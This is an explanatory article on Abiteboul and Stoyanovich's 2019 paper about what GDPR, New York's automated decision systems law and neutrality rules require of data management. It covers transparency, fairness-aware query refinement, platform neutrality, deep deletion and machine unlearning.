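# Abiteboul and Stoyanovich's 2019 paper on what new regulation asks of data management

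## The paper, its authors and the laws it answers

Data management is the branch of computer science that deals with storing, combining and querying data. Its researchers designed the database systems that banks, hospitals, governments and web companies run on, and for decades judged them mainly by speed and reliability. In *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), Serge Abiteboul of the French research institute Inria and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University told their fellow researchers that new laws had changed what counts as a good system.

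This nine-page position paper has no experiments or software. The authors review recent regulation and identify problems that database researchers could work on. They cover three sets of rules: the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a New York City law on software that makes government decisions or helps officials make them, and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The *ACM Journal of Data and Information Quality* received and accepted the paper in December 2018 and published it in June 2019, after a preprint appeared online in March.

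### From ethics to law

The two authors had been making a version of this case since 2015. That October they published a plea for "responsible" data analysis in *Le Monde*, and in November an essay, *Data, Responsibly*, on the blog of SIGMOD, a professional group for database researchers. They wrote that people now trust algorithms with decisions from automatic trading to online dating, and that the need to control that power is clearest in the analysis of very large datasets.

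They kept the title *Data, Responsibly* for a conference tutorial in Bordeaux the following March. In it, Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Miklau (2016) named three properties of responsible analysis. Fairness meant lack of bias, whether from the data or from the algorithm. Non-discrimination meant serving people with uncommon needs as well as the majority. Transparency meant that users could know and control what a service records about them and how it uses that information. Most of the technical work they surveyed came from data mining and algorithms research, and they wanted database researchers to contribute too.

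Two meetings at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, followed in 2016. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich helped organise one of them, and its report, *Data, Responsibly (Dagstuhl Seminar 16291)* (Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, 2016), described responsible data use as "not yet part of the mainstream research agenda" in computer science. The other was a workshop on the theory of databases. Its report, *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management* (2017), has 21 editors, including Abiteboul and Stoyanovich, and makes ethics one of seven research themes. The phrase "by design" already occurs there, but in a smaller role than in 2019, when it described the whole system. The editors imagine a tool that would accompany an analyst from the moment of choosing the data and raise questions about whether the choice is fair.

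Regulation stayed in the background of these early texts, but both authors then took public posts. On 12 January 2018 the president of France's National Assembly appointed Abiteboul to the board of Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, which enforces net neutrality. Arcep's *The President of the National Assembly appoints Serge ABITEBOUL* (2018) gives the term as six years, not renewable, and he served until January 2024. In May 2018 New York's mayor appointed Stoyanovich to the task force that the city's new law had created. The paper mentions neither appointment, but together they probably explain why it presents a municipal law that set up a committee, alongside the GDPR, as an example of a global trend.

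### What the GDPR gives people

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and it became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It applies to companies and public bodies alike. It protects personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person, whom the regulation calls the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it answers for the processing. Out of a long regulation Abiteboul and Stoyanovich select four rights:

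- to be informed about the collection and use of one's data (Articles 13 and 14);
- to have errors corrected, or "rectification" (Article 16);
- to have data deleted, or "erasure", on any of several listed grounds (Article 17);
- to receive one's data from one service and pass it to another, or "portability" (Article 20).

The selection suits the paper's readers because each right corresponds to an operation on stored data: describing, changing, deleting or exporting it. It leaves out Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The omission is surprising because the paper is so concerned with automated decisions.

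The authors also oversimplify when they write that lawful processing "is predicated on the data subject's informed consent". Consent is one of six legal bases in Article 6. A controller may also process data to carry out a contract with the person, to comply with a law, to protect someone's vital interests, to perform a public task, or to pursue its own legitimate interests where the person's interests do not override them. For example, an employer does not need the staff's permission to report salaries to the tax office.

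A database designer who followed the paper's wording might store one consent flag per customer. Under the actual regulation, the designer has to record the legal basis for each use of the data, because a person's rights depend on that basis. The right to portability applies only where the basis is consent or a contract. Withdrawing consent entitles a person to erasure only if the controller has no other legal ground for keeping the data. This makes the bookkeeping harder than Abiteboul and Stoyanovich suggest, which if anything strengthens their case for planning it early.

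On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. They would narrow the definition of personal data to data from which the organisation holding it could reasonably identify the person, and would loosen the duty to inform in some simple cases. The definition matters most for database designers, since every right listed above depends on it.

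### New York's law and what came of it

The first draft of the New York bill would have required agencies to publish the source code of their systems, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a New York privacy group. The Council replaced that requirement with a task force. The amended bill, *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), became Local Law 49 of 2018 on 11 January that year.

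The law defines an automated decision system (ADS) as any computerised implementation of an algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions". It gave the task force 18 months to recommend how the city should decide which systems need oversight, how a person could get an explanation of a decision, and how officials could tell whether a system disproportionately affects people of a given race, age, gender or other protected group. The task force also had to advise what to do for people harmed by a system, what information to publish, and whether agencies could feasibly archive their systems together with the data.

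The law applied only to city agencies whose heads the mayor appoints. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich still expected its effects to spread, since agencies buy much of their software from private companies, and they expected other American cities to pass similar laws. But the law only ordered a report, and under its last clause nobody has to comply with the recommendations, so they are wrong to describe it as "mandating that ADS safeguard against bias and discrimination".

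The task force struggled even to produce those. On 4 April 2019, a few weeks after the preprint appeared, Stoyanovich and a fellow member, Solon Barocas, complained to the City Council that the city had not identified a single system to the members, despite numerous requests (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). The day before the hearing, officials had finally suggested that they might provide two examples, but they gave no date. The members had been designing "ADS Cards", forms on which a system's developers and operators would describe it in detail, until the city made them stop at the start of the year for reasons that, the two wrote, "remain unclear".

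The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) published its final report that November. It recommended a central office to advise agencies, decide which systems should get attention first, publish information about them and assess them for unequal effects. By then the members had reviewed four real systems, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. They could not agree on whether the office should have enforcement powers, or on a definition of an ADS to replace the one in the law. Read literally, the law's definition covers an official adding up a column in a spreadsheet. In December the AI Now Institute published a critical shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), which gave another account of the process. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute, had been a member of the task force.

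Binding rules arrived slowly and in pieces:

- Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated hiring tools and reaches private employers, whom the earlier law had left alone. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country.
- Local Law 35 of 2022 requires agencies to report every year on the algorithmic tools they use. Compliance has been inconsistent, according to the Council, whose view Government Technology reported.
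- On 25 November 2025 the Council passed a package called the GUARD Act. One of its bills sets up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools before deployment, take complaints from the public and order corrective action; the bill tracker intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) records a vote of 48 to 0. Another, in the sponsor's summary, New York City Council's *City Council establishes new AI oversight office other AI initiatives* (2025), sets mandatory standards for fairness testing, privacy and independent evaluation.

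In 2025 the Council voted for roughly the office that the task force had recommended in 2019, this time with some power to act. City & State (2025) counted the package as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's own use of such tools. McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, reported that in August 2026 the state comptroller found the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI.

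### Responsibility by design

Abiteboul and Stoyanovich compress their thesis into three words, "responsibility by design", and spread the support for it over the whole paper. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Laws such as the GDPR place duties on whoever runs a data system.
2. Whether an organisation can meet these duties depends on how its system collects, stores and combines data.
3. Adding the necessary machinery to a finished system is very costly or impossible.
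4. Designers should therefore treat the duties as system requirements from the start.

In engineering, a system requirement is a property that a system must have before anyone accepts it as finished. For example, a bank's database must not lose a payment when the power fails, and no bank would agree to add that protection later.

The GDPR plainly creates legal duties. New York's law did not in 2019, and whether net neutrality rules did depended on the country, since American regulators had repealed theirs in 2017. The paper adds most by linking legal duties to data handling. Lawyers can read the GDPR's Article 17 without asking where a company keeps its backups, but engineers have to ask, because a company can't delete a customer's data thoroughly unless it knows where each copy went and what its programs computed from it. If nobody recorded that at the time, it may be impossible to reconstruct.

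The claim that these requirements cannot be added to finished systems is the paper's most important and least supported. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich imagine a systems engineer who hears that deletion must extend to caches and backups and answers "this cannot be done", short of rebuilding everything. They give no costs and no example of a company that tried. In a January 2020 lecture, *Responsible Data Management*, Abiteboul (2020) made the milder claim that checking whether an analysis was responsible is "easier if responsibility is taken into account as early as possible". "Easier" is more defensible because the GDPR applied from its first day to systems built long before it, and if later additions never worked, nearly every company in Europe would have had to start again or break the law. The stronger claim has modest support from New York, where the task force made no general recommendation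 on archiving. Its members could not settle which parts of a system (software, data, algorithms, results) an agency could feasibly keep, or at what cost.

The EU's legislators had already reached the same conclusion for personal data. Article 25 of the GDPR, on "data protection by design and by default", requires controllers to build in safeguards both when they decide how to process data and while they process it. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich do not mention it, although it would have been their best legal support. They extend the idea to fairness, transparency and neutrality.

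Abiteboul and Stoyanovich need more argument to extend their case from legal norms to ethical ones. In the abstract they say that "legal and ethical norms" cannot be an afterthought, but in the introduction and conclusion they mention only legal norms. The four steps work for law because a regulator can fine a company that ignores the GDPR. An ethical norm that no law backs creates no legal duty, so a designer needs some other reason to follow it.

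Abiteboul and Stoyanovich argue that the field has to change its culture. Efficiency, accuracy and utility "cannot be the primary goal", they write, and researchers must balance them against equitable treatment of historically disadvantaged groups and accountability to the people affected by decisions and to the general public. Balancing fits a little awkwardly with the idea of a requirement, which engineers usually meet first before making the system as fast as they can. They can treat correcting a wrong address on request this way, but often not fairness, because someone has to choose which kind of fairness to pursue and how much accuracy to give up for it, and the paper has no rule for making that choice.

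Abiteboul and Stoyanovich's last proposal, which requires no new duties on companies, is to teach the public more about data and give users precise information about how products work. Better-informed people could choose services that protect their privacy and understand the explanations that systems give them. User associations could advise them and support class actions when disputes arise. The idea is appealing, but it depends on that information being available. Nearly a year after their appointment, the members of an official task force in New York had not yet seen a description of a single system.

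## Transparency, fairness and neutrality: checking how a system treats people and services

### Why source code is not enough

Abiteboul and Stoyanovich say that asking only for a system's source code, as New York's bill originally did, is a narrow reading of transparency. Publishing code helps, they write, if it is readable, well documented and complete, but it is rarely enough, because a system's behaviour also depends on its data. For example, a program that learns to predict who will repay a loan may be a few hundred lines of code that search past loans for patterns. The same code could make different predictions if those loans came from one rich suburb rather than the whole country.

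Abiteboul and Stoyanovich therefore ask for data transparency. The simplest form is publishing the datasets on which developers trained and tested a system. But much of that data describes real people, and a bank that published its loan records to prove that it treats customers fairly would expose those customers. Where privacy forbids publication, the authors want vendors to publish summaries of the statistical properties that help outsiders interpret decisions. Vendors should also explain how they produced the data and why it suits the task, since organisations often reuse data collected for another purpose. Hospital bills, for example, record how much care people received rather than how ill they were.

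Summaries can leak secrets too. If a firm publishes the average salary in a team of five before and after one person leaves, anyone can work out what that person earned. The paper's suggested protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on such leaks. A program that publishes statistics satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

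P(output from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from D′ is in S).

The publisher chooses the number ε. When it is close to zero, the two probabilities are almost equal, so the output reveals very little about any one person. In practice, the program adds random noise to each figure. The paper does not discuss how this noise affects small groups. An error of ten people hardly matters in a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 12 useless, and small minorities are often the groups whose treatment outsiders most want to check.

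Abiteboul and Stoyanovich also suggest synthetic data, invented records that reproduce chosen features of the real ones. Researchers can study these records freely, but can reliably find only the patterns that the maker chose to preserve. Finally, Abiteboul and Stoyanovich mention "nutritional labels", short summaries of a dataset or model that software would generate, based on the labels on food packaging. In 2018, a team that included Stoyanovich had presented such a label for rankings.

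### The score of 42

The paper illustrates the need for explanations with a person who enters her data into a system that ranks people for access to a service and gets back a score of 42. She cannot learn from the number alone why she got it, how she compares with others, or how she could raise it. The paper's real-world example is FICO, the American credit score.

A similar case reached the EU's highest court. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this decision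 then asked the EU court what information the company had to provide.

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered on 27 February 2025, and its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

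In Europe, the woman who scored 42 could now find out why, and perhaps what would have raised her score. The press release does not mention comparison with other people. The right comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to one's data, which is not among the four rights the paper selects. It can apply to both the agency that computes a score and the company that turns the customer away. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that a score counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it.

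Abiteboul and Stoyanovich argue that disclosing an algorithm is not enough, because code means little without data. The court also finds disclosure insufficient, but because a customer cannot understand the algorithm. An individual explanation lets one customer challenge one decision, but showing that a company refuses women twice as often as men requires statistics on many decisions. The ruling therefore supports what the paper says about explanations but does little for its demand that vendors inform the public about their data.

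The judges also addressed trade secrets. The 2017 Dagstuhl report by Abiteboul and colleagues gave both privacy and business considerations as reasons why full disclosure may be impossible, but the 2019 paper discusses only privacy. Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

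Less than two weeks after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority wrote about it to the trade body for financial service providers (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The duty to describe what the company actually applied is the demanding part for engineers. A company that updates its scoring model every month has to know which version scored a customer in March, and on what data.

### Bias before the algorithm

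Most of the fairness research the paper cites concerns the classifier, the program that makes the final decision to sort people into groups such as "interview" and "reject". Abiteboul and Stoyanovich object that this work assumes clean and reliable input. Before a classifier runs, people have usually cleaned the data, combined several sources, queried the result for suitable records and perhaps ranked them, and bias can enter at every step. A cleaning program that deletes incomplete records may remove more applicants from schools with poor record-keeping. Software that combines two sources by matching surnames may lose the records of women who changed their surnames when they married. A ranking by test scores favours people who could pay for coaching.

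*Fairness & friends in the data science era* (Catania, Guerrini and Accinelli, 2022), a survey of research on these earlier steps, traces the idea of enforcing fairness along the whole pipeline to a 2016 text by Abiteboul and others. The 2019 paper works through one example, a query that returns 900 men and 100 women. The example uses statistical parity, which requires the people who receive an outcome to have the same demographic make-up as the population. Women are half of the population, so half of the successful candidates must be women to satisfy parity.

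Abiteboul and Stoyanovich propose to relax the query, which means loosening its conditions so that it returns more records, in this case 1,000 men and 500 women. They give no number of places. With 100 places, the results are:

| Query | Men in pool | Women in pool | Men who succeed | Women who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 50 (5.6%) | 50 (50%) |
| Relaxed | 1,000 | 500 | 50 (5%) | 50 (10%) |

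A woman in the pool was nine times as likely to succeed as a man, and is now twice as likely. When the places are split evenly between women and men, this ratio equals the number of men in the pool divided by the number of women, however many places there are. The gap would therefore disappear only if the pool had as many women as men.

The number of successful women stays at 50, but the classifier now picks them from 500 candidates instead of 100, so it can be more selective. It also depends less on a quota, because if it accepted men and women at the same rate, the original pool would produce 10 successful women and the relaxed pool 33.

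Whether relaxing the query helps depends on who the 400 additional women and 100 additional men are. They may be as good as everyone else if the old condition was arbitrary, such as a list of favoured universities, but worse if it demanded a skill that the job needs. In that case, relaxing the query would replace one problem with another. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich also assume that some relaxation brings in four times as many women as men, which may not be possible with real data.

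### Turning the example into software

Stoyanovich and three co-authors later developed the idea into an algorithm in *Query Refinement for Diversity Constraint Satisfaction* (Li, Moskovitch and colleagues, 2023). The algorithm takes a query and a list of requirements for its result, such as "at least two women", and looks for the smallest changes to the query that satisfy them all.

In Abiteboul and Stoyanovich's opening example, a company searches 14 applicants for computer science graduates with a grade average of at least 3.85. It finds three, including one woman and no Asian applicants. When it also accepts electrical engineers, it finds eight candidates, four of them women. The company can interview only five people, so it raises the minimum grade to 3.90, which leaves two women and two men, with every racial group in the pool represented. The higher minimum also excludes a Black computer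 science graduate whom the original search had selected.

The number of possible changes grows very fast with the number of conditions, and Li and colleagues prove that no algorithm can be guaranteed to find all the smallest changes in polynomial time. Their algorithm still works well in practice. It labels each record with the values that determine whether a query selects it, so it can test a changed query by arithmetic on the labels instead of running the query again. It also skips large groups of changes that cannot be the answer. In tests on patient records, American census data and a standard business benchmark, it was about 100 times faster than an exhaustive search using the same labels, and in some tests the exhaustive search did not finish within three hours.

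In one test, an imaginary hospital offers financial help to patients with an income of at most 100,000, at least four children and at least five medical complications. The query selects 42 of 887 patients, with too few from one racial group and one age group. To get 5% more people from each, the hospital can lower the minimum to three children, which favours smaller families; lower the minimum to four complications, which favours healthier patients; or raise the income limit to 134,000, which favours richer patients. The algorithm finds these options quickly, but the hospital still has to decide which patients most deserve help.

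Changing the query also has a legal advantage. Li and colleagues say that adding a woman to the list because she is a woman would be illegal in American hiring, housing and lending, whereas changing the criteria for everyone is usually legal. They cite the University of Texas, which could not explicitly prefer Black applicants but could admit students by their rank in their own school, and so took top students from poorly performing segregated schools. By this reasoning, the 2019 example would still have a legal problem if it concerned American jobs, because its final 50-50 split treats men and women differently.

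*Erica* (Li, Silberstein and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated an interactive tool from the same line of work on several real datasets. *Query Refinement for Diverse Top-k Selection* (Campbell, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2024) then extended the method to rankings, where only the first few places matter. Changing a query's conditions cannot reorder the candidates, so sometimes no change meets the requirements. The program therefore looks for a change that comes close enough. It failed in only 2 of 132 experiments, but the team had deliberately set requirements that could usually be met.

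The newest successor, Algarni, Glavic and colleagues' *Efficient Query Repair for Aggregate Constraints* (2025), comes closest to the original example. It lets the user limit the gap between two groups' success rates, whereas earlier programs could only enforce head counts. In the 2019 example, with 100 places, that gap falls from 44 percentage points to 5. The 2025 paper's opening example allows a gap of 20 points. On healthcare data, its method was at least ten times faster than brute force.

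These experiments mainly measure speed. The researchers keep the new query close to the old one, or its results close to the old results, to preserve what the user wanted. They do not test whether the added people do the job as well, or need the help as much, as the people the original query selected.

### Definitions that exclude each other

All these programs need their user to define fairness, and even statistical parity has two versions. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich compare the successful candidates with the general population, which gives women 50 of the 100 places. Catania and colleagues also describe a comparison with the candidates who enter the selection, which would give women 10 places for the original query.

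Other definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 50 people in group A but only 20 in group B would repay. In both groups, the bank approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Its error rates are the same for both groups, which researchers call equalised odds. In group A it approves 40 people who would repay and 10 who would not, so 80% of those approved would repay. In group B it approves 16 of each, so only 50% would. This violates predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved applicants would repay in each group. If the bank corrects this, its error rates become unequal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that this conflict always arises except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups that repay at the same rate.

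Abiteboul and Stoyanovich find such results neither surprising nor even negative. They write that fairness is subjective, political and dependent on context, and they expect no global agreement on it. They point to a long American debate over disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a trait such as race) and disparate impact (when a rule that looks neutral hurts one group more). In one example, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this discriminated against those who had passed. Their other example, a lawsuit over the use of race in Harvard's admissions, was still open when they wrote, and Harvard lost it in 2023.

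Abiteboul and Stoyanovich propose building methods that can work with several definitions of fairness and show the trade-offs between them. This makes sense for engineers, since a tool tied to one definition would be useless wherever the law used another. Algarni and colleagues have built part of what they propose. Their users can write different fairness measures as formulas and choose among several repaired queries. But the program ranks the repairs by closeness to the original query, and does not show how much satisfying one measure worsens the result on another.

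The weakness of the proposal is that whoever operates the tool chooses the definition of fairness, so a company can pick the one that makes its system look best. Requiring companies to publish their results under the definitions they rejected would help. In 2017 Abiteboul and colleagues wrote that researchers had reached no consensus on which fairness measures suit which tasks, and five years later Catania and colleagues repeated the sentence almost word for word.

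### Neutrality between services

Neutrality also means equal treatment, but of services instead of people. A woman whom a bank refuses because of her sex has a complaint about fairness. A travel website that a search engine hides because it competes with the engine's own has a complaint about neutrality. Users suffer as well, since they lose some of their freedom to choose. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich distinguish three kinds:

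- **Net neutrality** concerns internet providers, and covers prices as well as traffic. A provider violates it by slowing YouTube down, but also by offering Facebook free outside the customer's data package. The authors accept some exceptions, such as guaranteed quality for emergency services.
- **Device neutrality** concerns equipment, for example whether a smartphone blocks some apps and favours others.
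- **Platform neutrality** concerns services that list or recommend other services, such as search engines and booking sites.

App stores fall under both platform neutrality and device neutrality, because a store is a platform and, on some phones, the main way to install software.

Violations of net neutrality are hard to prove from outside. A video may stutter because the provider slows it down, the server is far away or someone else in the house is downloading a film. Different measures of the same traffic often disagree. One test is to send the same traffic twice, once openly and once encrypted, so that the provider can recognise the video only when it is sent openly. A consistent difference in speed then suggests discrimination. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich leave this work to specialists in networks and internet measurement, because it has little to do with storing or querying data.

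A search engine or booking site is essentially a very large system for querying and ranking. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich want research on verifying that such a platform applies only editorial policies that it has made public, and that its results are otherwise comprehensive, impartial and "based solely on relevance". This is hard to check because a search engine has to put some results above others, whereas a network can treat all messages alike. If a rival's website appears on page three, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it was ranked low because it belongs to a competitor or because it is a poor website. The outsider also sees only the results, which may vary with the user, place and time, and not the candidates that the engine left out.

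### What the law now requires

American net neutrality rules have changed twice since the paper appeared. The paper's account ends in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed the rules it had made two years earlier. The FCC restored them in 2024, but the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court struck them down on 2 January 2025. The judges held that internet access is legally an "information service", and that the FCC can impose net neutrality only on "telecommunications services". A new FCC majority therefore cannot simply bring the rules back, although the ruling left state laws such as California's in place. The EU has had a net neutrality regulation since 2015. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich thought India's 2018 rules were perhaps the strongest in the world.

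In 2019, no comparable law covered platform neutrality. The European Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, but it did so under general competition law, which required it to show that Google had abused a dominant position. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 instead sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. Article 6(5) forbids them to rank their own services more favourably than those of other companies, a practice known as self-preferencing. The Act also requires the companies behind the main phone operating systems to let users remove most preinstalled apps and install rival app stores.

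On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, was breaking the self-preferencing ban. According to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), Google Search rankings favour Alphabet's own services for comparing shops and for finding flights, trains and places to stay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, reported that the €890 million fine also covers restrictions on developers who sell through Google's Play Store. The Commission imposed the fine despite looming new US tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026).

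The Digital Markets Act requires less than Abiteboul and Stoyanovich call for. A search engine could comply with Article 6(5) and still favour large hotel chains over small ones, as long as it owned neither. But this narrower rule is easier to enforce, because the Commission only has to compare how a platform treats its own services and similar services from others, without defining perfect relevance. Unlike outside researchers, the Commission can also demand access to a company's data and algorithms.

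## Erasing and moving personal data

Abiteboul and Stoyanovich devote one part of their paper to the GDPR's right to erasure and another to its right to portability. Erasure conflicts with database designers' long-standing aim of preventing data loss, and portability helps customers leave for a competitor, which companies have little reason to support.

Abiteboul and Stoyanovich say that the right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten, arose from people's wish not to be stigmatized forever for something they once did. They say the GDPR mainly led to a wave of requests to search engines to remove links, but that wave began in 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people could ask Google to remove certain links if their privacy outweighed the public's interest in the information. The GDPR extended the right to all controllers when it began to apply in 2018. They object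 that Google's decisions on these requests are opaque, and that the company acquired against its will a "questionable power to adjudicate".

### What deep deletion involves

Abiteboul and Stoyanovich want deletion to be permanent and deep, meaning that it reaches everything that depends on the deleted data. If a customer asks an online shop to erase her data, the shop first has to find every copy. Her address may be in the order system, at the company that sends the newsletter and in an analyst's spreadsheet. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) describe how the phone company Rebtel Networks granted an erasure request and then kept sending marketing emails to the same address.

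Deleting a record can also damage the rest of the database. If order 712 in a shop's database refers to customer 58 and someone deletes customer 58, the order is left with a dangling pointer, a reference to a record that no longer exists. Many databases can prevent this by refusing the deletion or by deleting the order as well, but the shop may need the order for its accounts.

Even after the shop deletes every copy of the customer's data, her purchases may still influence a sales forecast or a list of likely buyers. To find such results, the shop needs provenance, a record of what its programs computed from her data. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich say that systems in everyday use typically lack a strong way to record it.

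Companies have to keep some data. Danish law requires bookmakers to store betting data for five years, so Bet365 could refuse to erase it, although the regulator faulted the company for not telling the customer why. A deletion program therefore needs a record of how long the law requires the company to keep each item. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities cooperate, reported on a survey of 764 controllers. Its report, *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), describes one controller that applied its longest retention period to all its data. Other controllers kept a table that matched each type of data with its legal basis and retention period, a practice the board commends.

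Abiteboul and Stoyanovich ask whether deletion should extend to backups and to caches, the temporary copies that speed up a system. Editing a backup is risky because a company relies on it after a hardware failure or a ransomware attack. The European Data Protection Board accepts that changing backups is not always advisable, but it expects a company that leaves them unchanged to record erasure requests and reapply them to any system it restores. This is much easier than editing old backups, but the list of requests also contains personal data. Belgium's regulator reprimanded a company for storing too much about erasure requests in its logs. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", and the board is still considering guidance on what that means for backups.

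The customer also has no way to check the result. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich write that for years, people who closed a Facebook account and later reopened it found all their data unchanged. Facebook then let users request deletion, but gave them no proof that it had happened. Users have reason to be suspicious, since Sun and colleagues found 17 cases in which controllers falsely replied that they had erased the data. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it. A company may convince an inspector with its internal records, but customers cannot see those records.

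The GDPR does not specify how thorough deletion must be, and companies have done either too little or too much. Brico Privé, a French online shop, deactivated customers' accounts but kept their data, and France's regulator fined it €500,000. After removing a link from its search results, Google told the website that had published the page. Sweden's regulator penalised this practice because Google had no legal basis for passing on the removal request, which itself reveals something about the person who made it.

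### Inferring what someone deleted

A company can delete every copy of a fact and still leave enough information for others to work it out. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases*, illustrate this with a company's staff records. Employee 5 asks the company to delete her pay band:

| Employee | Team | Title | Level | Pay band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
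| 1 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | B4 |
| 2 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | B4 |
| 3 | Ads | Software engineer | L5 | B5 |
| 4 | Infrastructure | Reliability engineer | L4 | B4 |
| 5 | Ads | Software engineer | L4 | *deleted* |

Employees 1 and 2 have the same team, title and level as employee 5, and both are in band B4. Anyone who knows that the company standardises its pay can conclude that employee 5 is too. Hiding her level would not be enough, because the records also name her manager, and managers supervise only a narrow range of levels.

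Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deletion. Logical deletion removes a value from query results. Physical deletion also removes its bytes from storage, which may happen much later. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, for example, keeps deleted records on disk until a clean-up program runs. Semantic deletion limits what people can infer about the deleted value.

Deleting more of employee 5's record to hide her pay band makes the data less useful, and the deletions themselves can reveal information about the band. Suppose that team and title predict pay only in band B3 and above, and that the program deletes them only when they would reveal the band. Someone who sees that they are missing can then infer that her pay is probably in B3 or higher. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, existing systems control what the remaining data reveals, but none of those they review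 controls what the pattern of deletions reveals.

Their proposed standard is relative because people could guess employee 5's pay from the company's pay scale before anyone entered it, and no database can prevent that. An earlier system by some of the same researchers tries to return the risk of inference to its level before the company stored the value. They also suggest allowing a small, fixed increase in that risk, much as differential privacy does, in return for far fewer extra deletions.

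This is a problem mainly when a company deletes part of a record. If employee 5 leaves and the company erases her whole row, nothing in the table connects her with band B4. But partial deletion is common, because tax or employment laws often require a company to keep the rest. Employee 5 also has no right to have her colleagues' pay erased, even though others can infer her own pay from it. A regulator probably wouldn't blame the company for that inference, so semantic deletion goes further than the GDPR clearly requires.

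### Models that have learned from the data

Abiteboul and Stoyanovich call for research on how deleting data affects data mining and predictive analytics, a direction that was "still unexplored" to the best of their knowledge. They overlooked Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang's 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which dealt with removing a record's influence from everything a system had learned or derived from it.

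Cao and Yang's method works for programs that learn from totals. A simple spam filter, for example, counts how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. If the word "prize" occurs in 1,000 spam messages and one of them has to be erased, the program changes the count to 999, which is what it would have been without that message. Training a neural network instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little at a time, and each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones, so nobody can simply subtract one person's contribution.

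The sure way to remove the influence of a person's data from a trained neural network is to train the network again without that data, which takes a lot of computation. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. To forget a record, a company retrains only the model that was trained on it, but each model learns from less data and may be less accurate. Other methods adjust the finished network to weaken the record's influence, but it is hard to prove that none remains. In 2026 Sun and colleagues still called the field "nascent", with no solution that is general or efficient.

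A company may not know which training data to remove. Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from billions of photos on the internet without recording who was in them. When Europeans asked it to erase their data, it told them to send photos of themselves so it could search for matches. Several regulators saw this requirement as an obstacle to people's rights, and it contributed to fines of more than €40 million. Labelling the photos at the start would have helped Clearview find them, which better unlearning could not have done.

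### Would engineers have to start again?

The paper's imagined engineer saw no alternative to a complete rebuild. Sun and colleagues looked for an alternative in Elasticsearch, a widely used open-source search engine. When a user deletes a document, Elasticsearch at first only marks it as deleted. Copies can survive in its index, caches, transaction log, event logs and backups, and on any other server that holds a duplicate. Elasticsearch has no command to remove a single chosen document from most of these places.

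Sun and colleagues added thorough deletion to Elasticsearch with an external program of about 450 lines of Python. The program makes Elasticsearch rebuild the affected parts of its index without the deleted documents, empties the caches, clears the transaction log and edits the event logs. It then restores the backup on another server, deletes the documents there and makes a new backup to replace the old one.

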